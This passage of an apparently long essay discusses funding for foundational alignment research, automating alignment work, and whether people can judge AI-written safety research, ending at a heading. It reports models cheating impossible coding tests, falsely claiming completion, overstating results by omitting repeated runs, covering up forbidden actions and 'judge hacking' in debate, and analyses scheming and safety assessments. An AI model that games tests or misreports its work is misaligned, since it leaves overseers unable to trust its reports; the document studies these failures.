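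Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team had tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now puts more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proven difficult, and the company needs help with its current models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

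The prospect of automation explains little of what has happened so far. MIRI left because it thought alignment research was too slow for the time available. At Google DeepMind, the main reason was slow progress, and short timelines added urgency. The reasons Lindsey puts first concern the behaviour of current models. These retreats are evidence that long-term programmes are in a weak position even before automation gives their sponsors another reason to drop them. They do not prove that the prospect of AI researchers is already driving out foundational work.

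### Whether the retreat came too early

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected effect. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. He said that MIRI's founders, who had given up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence, at least knew what progress toward it would feel like, and he worried that the next generation might give up without ever having known.

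One commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another said that open-ended curiosity had driven much of AI's progress, so encouraging more of it could do harm. Google DeepMind's team partly agreed with Ngo. It accepted that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagreed about how much. But it thought researchers' own tastes already draw too many people to basic science. It recommended that researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally seeing signs of success within two weeks, and then decide deliberately whether to continue.

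A two-week check suits a field where researchers can run an experiment in an afternoon. It would probably have stopped most agent foundations research, since a theorist may have nothing to show for months. The team acknowledged that research with slower feedback needs more time before each check, but didn't say how a funder should tell a slow programme from a failed one.

Work published in October 2026 suggests that interpretability researchers may have misjudged how tangled neural networks are. Many had concluded that the networks were hopelessly tangled, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers can't study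 the neurons directly and first need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in 2019. He returned to the image network that contained it, where almost no neuron in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in a different model and with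 weaker tools.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the work should carry over to other models, but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, a mistaken concept misdirected a large research effort for about seven years, and more labour of the same kind wouldn't have corrected it, because someone had to question the concept itself.

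The episode also gives some support to waiting. Cammarata credits better tools and modern models, which would have arrived whether or not hundreds of people had worked on the problem in the meantime. He also imagines researchers using large numbers of AI agents to run experiments on neurons. So part of the work became easier with delay, provided someone was still interested enough to return to it.

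### New money for theory

While these teams pulled back, other funders put more money into foundational research. The UK institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and later partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Even if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, they would average £450,000 each, which might pay for a small team for a year or two.

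Not all of the projects are foundational, but many come from subjects such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The method could make it easier to predict which solution a network will learn, which is also an aim of singular learning theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

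The number of applications suggests that money can attract established researchers from outside alignment, which Resolution has yet to show with a much larger grant. It doesn't show that 800 teams had good ideas about alignment, and the institute's reviewers turned most of them down. Still, the UK institute and Coefficient Giving have both increased their spending on theory as automated research became plausible, so funders are not abandoning theory on the assumption that AI will do it.

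Braun guessed that one independent researcher on an ambitious programme could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. He also thinks grantmakers find such programmes hard to evaluate because the programmes rarely have good short-term milestones, although Coefficient Giving seemed to him to be working on this. He didn't blame the funders, and he expects the same bias in almost any research field. A grantmaker who believes that AI will do the work in three years has another reason to pass over a proposal that is already hard to assess.

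### Which problems people could hand to AI

David Africa's five properties help predict when AI will be able to do a task. Someone deciding what to leave for AI also has to ask whether the results would be worth having and whether anyone would devote computing power to them. The table compares research on testing and monitoring current models with agent foundations on both kinds of question.

| | Testing and monitoring current models | Agent foundations |
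|---|---|---|
| **Can useless work look like progress?** | Yes, but trying it on new cases exposes a lot of it | Easily, since nobody agrees on how to measure progress |
| **Can many agents work at once?** | Yes, on separate experiments | Only once someone has solved the central problems |
| **Does the work divide into short tasks?** | Often | Rarely, because nobody understands the problems well enough to divide them |
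| **How directly would it help align superintelligence?** | Methods may fail on more capable systems | Very directly if it succeeds, though some of it may prove unnecessary |
| **Would AI companies see the point?** | They already need it | Probably not without a lot of persuasion |

Singular learning theory falls in between. Agents can run experiments in parallel and try to prove conjectures, but the link to safety still needs human judgement.

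Even honest AI agents could do useless research. A method that explains half of what a network does on some task makes an impressive paper, but a developer looking for hidden goals may need to explain 99%. If nobody had worked out what was needed, agents could produce thousands of papers on methods that explain only half. Human interpretability researchers did something similar when they spent so long improving the accuracy of sparse autoencoders.

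The loss in the last row of the table matters to anyone who plans to restart a programme later. Companies will probably control most of the AI labour, and they will use it for research whose value their staff can recognise. If the few people who understand agent foundations have left for other work, nobody will be in a position to argue for that research when the computing power becomes available, even if AI agents would have been good at it.

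How much work people can safely hand over to AI also depends on what they have done beforehand. An AI that isn't fully trustworthy can still be useful on a narrow, well-posed problem where people can recognise a good answer. It is much less useful, and more dangerous, if it is told to work out what alignment means. Early foundational research can turn some of that vague problem into narrow ones, so it is worth doing even if AI finishes every part of it. On this view, researchers should choose topics partly for how well they prepare problems for AI agents to work on, which counts against a long programme that yields nothing usable until its last step.

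Cotton-Barratt argues that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment. If so, anyone who plans to put off this research until AI can do it is assuming that most of the alignment problem will already have been solved by then. This is a reason not to treat conceptual research as just another task that can wait for AI.

Yet Cotton-Barratt's view also partly supports delay. He thinks the aim of automating empirical and direct work is to avoid a catastrophe for long enough to automate more, not to solve alignment outright. If that succeeds, conceptual research could wait until better AI help is available. The risk is that the methods may fail on a new generation of AI, and without a theory of why they worked on the last one, developers are partly relying on luck. He also favours direct efforts to automate conceptual research, such as collecting training data and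 designing benchmarks, but warns that these could contribute to dangerous technologies.

### The case for waiting

The largest drawback of foundational research is that it takes people away from other work. Ambitious interpretability drew in far more researchers than agent foundations ever did. In 2025, 100 to 200 people were reverse-engineering networks and another 50 to 100 were working on sparse autoencoders and related methods, although the two groups probably overlap. Transformer counted about 600 people in all of AI safety that year. A long-standing critic of ambitious interpretability, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, said that the approach had dominated for years and that the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. Many of the researchers who pursued it could have been testing models, designing safeguards or mentoring junior researchers.

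This is a good argument against letting one fashionable programme take a large share of the field. It gives little reason to cut programmes with three or ten people, because moving them elsewhere would add at most a percent or two to the field's other work. The most theoretical parts of foundational research employ few people, so postponing them would not free many researchers.

A newer argument for waiting comes from the AI proofs of 2026, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Agent foundations and singular learning theory are also largely mathematical. A theorist who spends three years on a proof that AI could find in a week in 2027 has wasted most of that time.

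People should probably leave some foundational work to AI now, or at least try AI on it first. This includes precise problems, such as calculating *λ* for a particular type of network or proving many of the theorems that singular learning theory still lacks. It also includes checking whether a proposed definition has consequences that nobody wants.

But proofs start from definitions, and true theorems can follow from a bad definition. A computer can check that a proof about "trust" is valid without anyone knowing whether the proof's definition matches what people care about. In the example of the AI and its successor, an AI today could presumably prove Löb's theorem very quickly. The harder steps were noticing that a question about safe successors could be stated in terms of provability, and then deciding that the answer showed a fault in that definition of trust rather than a limit on what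 AI systems can safely build.

AI could make this part easier as well. Agents could derive what follows from each of 50 proposed definitions of a trustworthy successor, and people could reject those with absurd results. That would be much faster than waiting for one theorist to discover each flaw. But people still wouldn't know which of the remaining definitions, if any, described a system they should trust.

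Funders convinced by the advances in mathematics would therefore move theorists from proving results to choosing definitions and explaining why those definitions matter. These funders would have little reason to close the programmes, because they would lose the people who know which definitions have already failed.

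## Whether enough people will be able to judge AI research

People still largely have to choose definitions and decide whether the research that AI produces is right. A field that has moved its experts elsewhere may not have enough people to judge that research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have made the most detailed case for worrying about this. They assume, generously, that the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

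### Errors that nobody gets to correct

Their paper considers a plan in which AI agents and people together study the next generation of AI before anyone deploys it. They produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the available evidence to estimate the probability that the new system is safe to deploy. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the system, and it helps assess its successor. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

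Bowkis and colleagues worry that, in this process, an assessment could look convincing but contain a serious error that nobody has noticed, leading developers to deploy a misaligned system. They set aside two other cases. A scheming agent could sabotage the process, or people and agents might fail to find a way to align the next system but know that they had failed.

They expect such errors because some research tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. A task is crisp if experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, as with proving a theorem. It is fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for a good answer. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, few people could write down what makes a photograph a picture of a bus, but they can easily tell whether it is one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed.

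A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, because they can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Someone must judge how much a good result on these substitutes reveals about behaviour in the real world. Someone must also combine many results that may share a weakness.

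Scientists have often misjudged research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, and abandoned it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected this mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have had more trouble correcting theirs. If an alignment assessment is too optimistic, researchers may discover the error only after developers have deployed the system, when it could already be causing a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem as a lack of safe feedback loops.

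The argument is much weaker for current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because they write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Developers can release such a model, find a fault and fix it. But methods that work on current models may fail on systems more capable than people, where a first mistake could do much more harm.

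### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research contains errors too, so anyone arguing against automation needs a reason to expect worse from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think training is one. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that human judges approve of. If the judges always catch arithmetic slips but seldom question the choice of test, the model learns to avoid arithmetic slips, and its remaining errors are the ones the judges tend to miss.

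Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look for it. Agents often share the same training, so they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Later, their arguments may use concepts that no person can understand.

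The danger grows once agents choose the measures as well as the methods. In Anthropic's experiments, people decided what the agents should improve. If an agent designs a measure with a flaw that nobody notices, the flaw affects every later result that relies on the measure.

Most of this is reasoning about future systems, and nobody has measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research of similar difficulty. The evidence that models report false successes is better. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. But the testers knew that any reported success had to be false, so these figures don't measure how often a reviewer would miss a less obvious error.

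*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that comes closer to ordinary research. Epoch gave each of two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human paper neither had seen. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques.

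Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, although the transcripts show that both had recognised this would be misleading. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so someone who read only the finished papers would have had little to object to. Epoch's researchers had to check each result to find what the write-ups left out, and they had an unusually clear standard because they knew the human paper's score. Reviewers of alignment research will often have no such number, so the same omissions would be harder to notice.

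### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment based on many papers can be badly wrong even if each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by AI agents, each offering evidence that the next system is not scheming. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large the error could be.

Suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is safe as it would be if the system were scheming. One paper then favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If the ten papers are independent, their odds multiply:

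3¹⁰ = 59,049

so together they favour "safe" by 59,049 to 1. A developer who began by thinking that scheming was as likely as not would now put the chance at about 0.002%.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten tests give reassuring results whether or not the system is scheming. Let *w* be the probability that the theory is wrong, and let *q* be the probability that one test misses a scheming system when the theory is right. If a safe system always passes, ten passes favour "safe" by

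1 / [*w* + (1 − *w*)*q*¹⁰] to 1

With more papers, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the odds can never exceed 1/*w*. Each row of the table uses the value of *q* for which a single paper still gives odds of exactly 3 to 1.

| Chance that the shared theory is wrong | Odds of "safe" after ten papers | Chance of scheming, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| 1% | About 100 to 1 | 1% |
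| 10% | About 10 to 1 | 9% |
| One in three | 3 to 1 | 25% |

In the last row, the nine papers after the first add no evidence. With even a 1% doubt about the theory, the probability that the system is scheming is roughly 600 times what the independent calculation gives.

Checking the ten papers one at a time would give the same result in every row, because each paper is equally good evidence by itself. To tell the rows apart, a reviewer has to notice the shared theory and judge how likely it is to be wrong. A researcher who has spent years on a rival theory may be much better able to do that than ten more people who learned the same methods as the agents. This is another reason to keep small foundational programmes going. People share mistaken assumptions too, as interpretability researchers did for about seven years if Cammarata is right about superposition.

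The dependencies in real evidence are harder to work out than this. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once. Developers could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers so that they have less to combine, but then they would have to trust the agent's choice.

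### What this means for staffing

In the early stages of automation, people set the targets, judge how far results will generalise and put together the safety assessment. Later, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to act more like a research funder evaluating the results of a grant. They would need to judge work they had not done themselves, in a field where agents had increasingly chosen the questions.

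Training as many expert judges as possible may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues consider selecting and training judges more carefully, designing better review tools and organising structured disagreement among reviewers, but they call such measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement has fundamental limits.

They want agents that perform these difficult tasks reliably in the first place, and see two possible routes. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the ability carrying over to tasks that people can't. Or they could use scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not evaluate alone, for instance by dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. The first route requires someone to predict what will carry over. The second still leaves people with difficult questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately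 misaligned model reveals about a new system. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers that share a weakness.

Keeping experts is therefore at most part of a remedy, but it is a necessary part, because research on either route needs people who know the right answer to a hard question and can tell when an agent has got it wrong. A funder who cut expert staff to pay for more agents would weaken the research meant to make the agents trustworthy.

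John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, puts much more weight on expertise. He starts from a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment would be in the same position. They might receive something that looked right, and if they didn't know it had failed, they couldn't learn from the failure and try again.

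In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it proposed. A colleague looks inside the model and correctly finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether people will be happy. Wentworth calls this an unusually obvious mistake and expects real ones to be subtler.

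Wentworth concludes that anyone who hopes to hand alignment over to AI should first become more expert in it. Even partial understanding helps, because people who understand somewhat more will catch somewhat more mistakes. But they need to understand how to align systems much smarter than people, and experience with methods that work only on today's models isn't enough. If he is right, far fewer people could judge the most important research than are employed in AI safety. His advice is also a reason not to move the few people who work on the hardest problems into building automation tools.

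### Pfau's exchange with Leike

Leike is far more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he argues that alignment researchers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He says they will be able to understand the model's work because alignment is their own area of expertise.

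Leike admits that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. To get around this, he suggests that models could try many ideas, including ones a researcher with better taste would skip, and people could filter the findings. Models could also replicate the most interesting results many times. He also suggests that if AI did all the engineering, researchers could still get far more done, since decisions that depend on taste take up only a small part of their time.

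Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Bowkis paper who now works at Resolution, replied that this overlooks what makes human science trustworthy. Individual scientists often judge badly, but different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research, the field loses that protection. Pfau also doubts that reviewers can pick out the fuzzy decisions and check only those. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody has time to review them all. As models go beyond what people can do, there will also be less human work to show them what good judgement looks like.

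Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does a growing share of the work while people still evaluate the important results. During that period, people would be able to notice a recurring error and instruct the models to avoid it. He also thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. For an AI at about human level, developers could collect examples of good judgement from alignment researchers.

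Pfau is right about replication. In the ten-paper example, repeating the tests lowers *q*, the chance that a sound test misses something, but doesn't change *w*, the chance that the shared theory is wrong. Leike's better answer is that people will evaluate the results that matter. This requires the field to have enough people who can do this throughout the transition, so the optimistic plan also gives funders a reason not to cut expert staff.

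But there is some pressure to favor AI tools over staff. Leike mentions an informal poll, from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, in which alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The trade was hypothetical, and it may well have been the right one for getting research done. It could still be harmful if the people they gave up were the ones who would have checked the research.

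### How well AI judges research now

If AI could judge research as well as experts do, a shortage of human judges would matter less. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reports a test of models on Epoch's own work. Staff gave the models tasks from their regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the output by the standards they use for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

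In one example of the problem with fuzzy tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Checking the count would not have revealed the mistake, because the count was correct. GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted it, and a reviewer needed to understand the experiment to notice.

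None of the six models that Epoch tested in November, including newer versions from both companies, met the employee standard either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Models already meet that standard on some simpler work. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. But judging research is much harder than drawing a chart, and an assessment that meets most of a standard can still contain a critical mistake.

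AI reviewers may also favour their own work. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Using reviewers from a different company's model family might reduce this bias, although models trained on similar data could still share assumptions.

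### Whether experts keep their skill

Juniors may never learn to judge research if AI does their work, and people who already have the skill may lose it through lack of practice. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these procedures.

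The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

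But the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors could explain some of the drop. One study of this kind makes it plausible that experts lose skill, but it doesn't show how common this is.

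Like a doctor watching a colonoscopy, a researcher reading a model's transcripts is looking for something rare that is easy to miss, so the comparison with alignment is fairly close in that respect. According to Leike, Claude now does most of the transcript reading for his team. This saves researchers a lot of tedious work, but they may be losing practice at recognising misbehaviour. A team could guard against that by having researchers read a random sample of transcripts without AI and comparing their findings with the AI's.

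The analogy is weaker for research judgement as a whole. A doctor repeats much the same visual search thousands of times, but a researcher who uses agents still has to choose questions and argue about results, and may do more of both. Keeping experts employed might preserve those skills, provided they don't spend all their time approving AI-written summaries.

### Why mathematicians have an easier time

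Mathematicians and computer scientists had to deal with a flood of AI research in 2026, and their experience gives some idea of what alignment reviewers could face. In October, OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts, then withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, making this a small example of the ten-paper problem.

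The error was corrected quickly and did no harm, since nobody had used the results dangerously in the meantime. Other errors may take longer to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Mathematicians also have Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step, which removes much of the need for expert reviewers. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts, roughly 325 of the 722, came with Lean proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For those, a person mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem that mathematicians care about. The other 400 or so need a reader who can follow the argument, or someone to translate it into code.

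Computer scientists have responded by asking people to show that they understand their own papers. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, set out experimental rules for 2027 in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) and said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

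Despite the limit, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention. An explanatory video at least gives reviewers evidence that one person has understood the argument. Alignment funders and companies could ask for such a video before they rely on an AI-written paper. A researcher who had only approved an agent's draft would struggle to explain why the test measured what the paper claimed.

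Proof checking won't help with most alignment claims. A claim such as "this model will not scheme after deployment" is about how a particular trained system will behave in situations nobody has fully described. To turn it into a theorem, someone would have to define scheming in terms a computer can use, describe the system and its surroundings accurately, and show that the assumptions hold in practice. Software could then check the deduction, but people would still have to judge the definition, the description and the evidence for the assumptions.

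For example, a computer can confirm that a model answered 9,990 of 10,000 test questions honestly, but not that it would be equally honest if it had something to gain from lying and no reason to suspect a test. Formal proofs are more useful for narrower claims, such as whether a piece of security software blocks an agent from reaching a file. The more of a safety assessment people can base on such claims, the fewer fuzzy judgements they have to make.

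### Whether checking is easier than producing

Supporters of automation reply that experts can judge research they couldn't do themselves. Many people can recognise a good chess move they would never have found. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. If so, a small group of people could supervise agents that are considerably better researchers than they are.

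A later reviewer of Wentworth's post disagrees with him, arguing that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it, so people can get some value from an expert they couldn't replace. If that were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone, which the reviewer doesn't believe. But the reviewer would want people to move one step at a time, think hard about each proposal and have strong protection against deception. A reckless company might instead ask its own AI about alignment and follow whatever reckless plan it suggested.

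On the questions that matter most, checking research may not be much easier than doing it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* gives the example of a 2021 dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, over how quickly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, but onlookers couldn't tell who was right. Readers of AI-written arguments about alignment could be just as confused.

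When someone points out a flaw in a paper, other people can usually check whether it is real, but when a reviewer finds none, they can't easily confirm that the paper has no flaws. A developer deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system needs to know that no flaws were missed. The claim that checking is easier therefore largely holds for research in general, but it is much less reassuring for safety assessments.

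AI can help with the search for flaws. Pfau has tested setups in which some AIs criticise a proposed answer and others defend it before a judge scores it. He reported that combining judgements this way beat a simple majority vote by about 20 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from averaging over more critics, and choosing the most damaging criticism usually added little. His tests included programming problems, where researchers can check whether the judge was right, and the gain may be smaller on alignment questions. The title of another post on his list reports both better accuracy and "judge hacking" when researchers trained models on debate, which suggests that some models learned to persuade the judge without being right.

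Other fields may help too. Carlsmith expects other sciences to have trouble evaluating AI research and to work on the problem, though the stakes there may be lower. Drug companies, for instance, have strong reasons to find out whether an AI's research is sound, and they can test its findings in trials. Methods developed in other sciences should transfer best to empirical alignment work and least well to conceptual questions.

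### How many judges the field needs

Perhaps a few excellent judges would be enough. Companies produce far fewer safety assessments than research papers, and each assessment needs only a small panel. Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the reading further by having an agent periodically produce a handful of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers would score these studies by whether a second agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Human reviewers could then study the new studies closely.

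The number of judges would matter less than how different they were. Suppose each judge catches 30% of serious errors. If five judges make independent mistakes, together they catch

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If five judges each catch 30% of errors and all miss the same ones, together they still catch only 30%. A panel of senior people who trained under the same mentors and work for the same company may be closer to this case than to one where each judge misses errors independently. So the field could manage with a few judges, but they would need to come from several research traditions, and the condensed studies would have to preserve any disagreement between those traditions.

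A small panel is also fragile. If three of its five members took jobs at the company whose system they were assessing, the panel would lose both expertise and independence. And the field can't choose its best judges in advance without a way to find out who judges well. It would have to keep a larger group practising and see whose judgements held up.

A test could settle much of this. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and that another team try to find them with AI help. To learn what this means for staffing, researchers could give the same papers to senior alignment researchers, recent fellows, scientists from other fields, and AI reviewers working alone. Some errors should affect a single paper, and others should come from an assumption that ten papers share. Each reviewing team would report the errors it found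 and estimate how likely the system was to be safe, so that the organisers could compare that estimate with the truth.

If fellows with AI help judged research as well as senior researchers, funders could worry much less about losing senior people as reviewers. If AI reviewers did as well on their own, the case for reallocation would be considerably stronger. If senior researchers did much better, especially at spotting assumptions the field shares, that would justify protecting their time even if doing so slowed automation. Scientists from other fields might also be good at spotting these assumptions because they never learned them. If so, the field could recruit judges much faster than it can train them.

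Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, since training tends to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. The organisers should therefore include real AI-written papers whose errors were discovered later. They should also repeat the test every year, with some rounds in which nobody may use AI, to see whether the human judges are losing their skill. If every team kept missing the shared assumptions, hiring more judges of the same kind would do little good, and developers would have no sound reason to trust an assessment that depended on them.

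## What happens if automation arrives later than planned

Tests of who can judge AI research would take years to give a clear answer, but funders have to decide sooner. They are reacting to plans with target dates, such as OpenAI's aim to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the alignment field has cut back on people by then, it will depend on that date being roughly right.

Automation could arrive late because technical progress slows or because companies and governments slow it deliberately. Either delay would postpone dangerous systems as well as AI help with alignment research. It would be worse if AI took over capabilities research and empirical alignment work on schedule while conceptual work still needed people, because dangerous systems would then arrive on time and only the help with the hardest questions would be late.

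### Slower technical progress

METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown. Starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported, and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks that take a skilled person a working year of 2,000 hours after

log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

or about 22 months. That would be autumn 2028, half a year after OpenAI's target.

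Measurement errors would not move the date much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about four months.

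More importantly, nobody knows how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, tries to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon this requires from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, the same forecasters had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). A tenfold increase in the horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from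 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the best case for a later date. It compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would lag about 18 months behind its performance on METR's tasks if both improved at the same rate. Naam thinks performance on real work is improving more slowly. However, he has little data from Anthropic, and critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead.

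The evidence from inside Anthropic points to an earlier date for automation. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

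All the AI Futures Project's forecasters responded by moving their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

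Tom Davidson also moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back progress later (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). The doubling at Anthropic rules out only the strictest version of that worry, in which extra research labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster.

### How past forecasts have done

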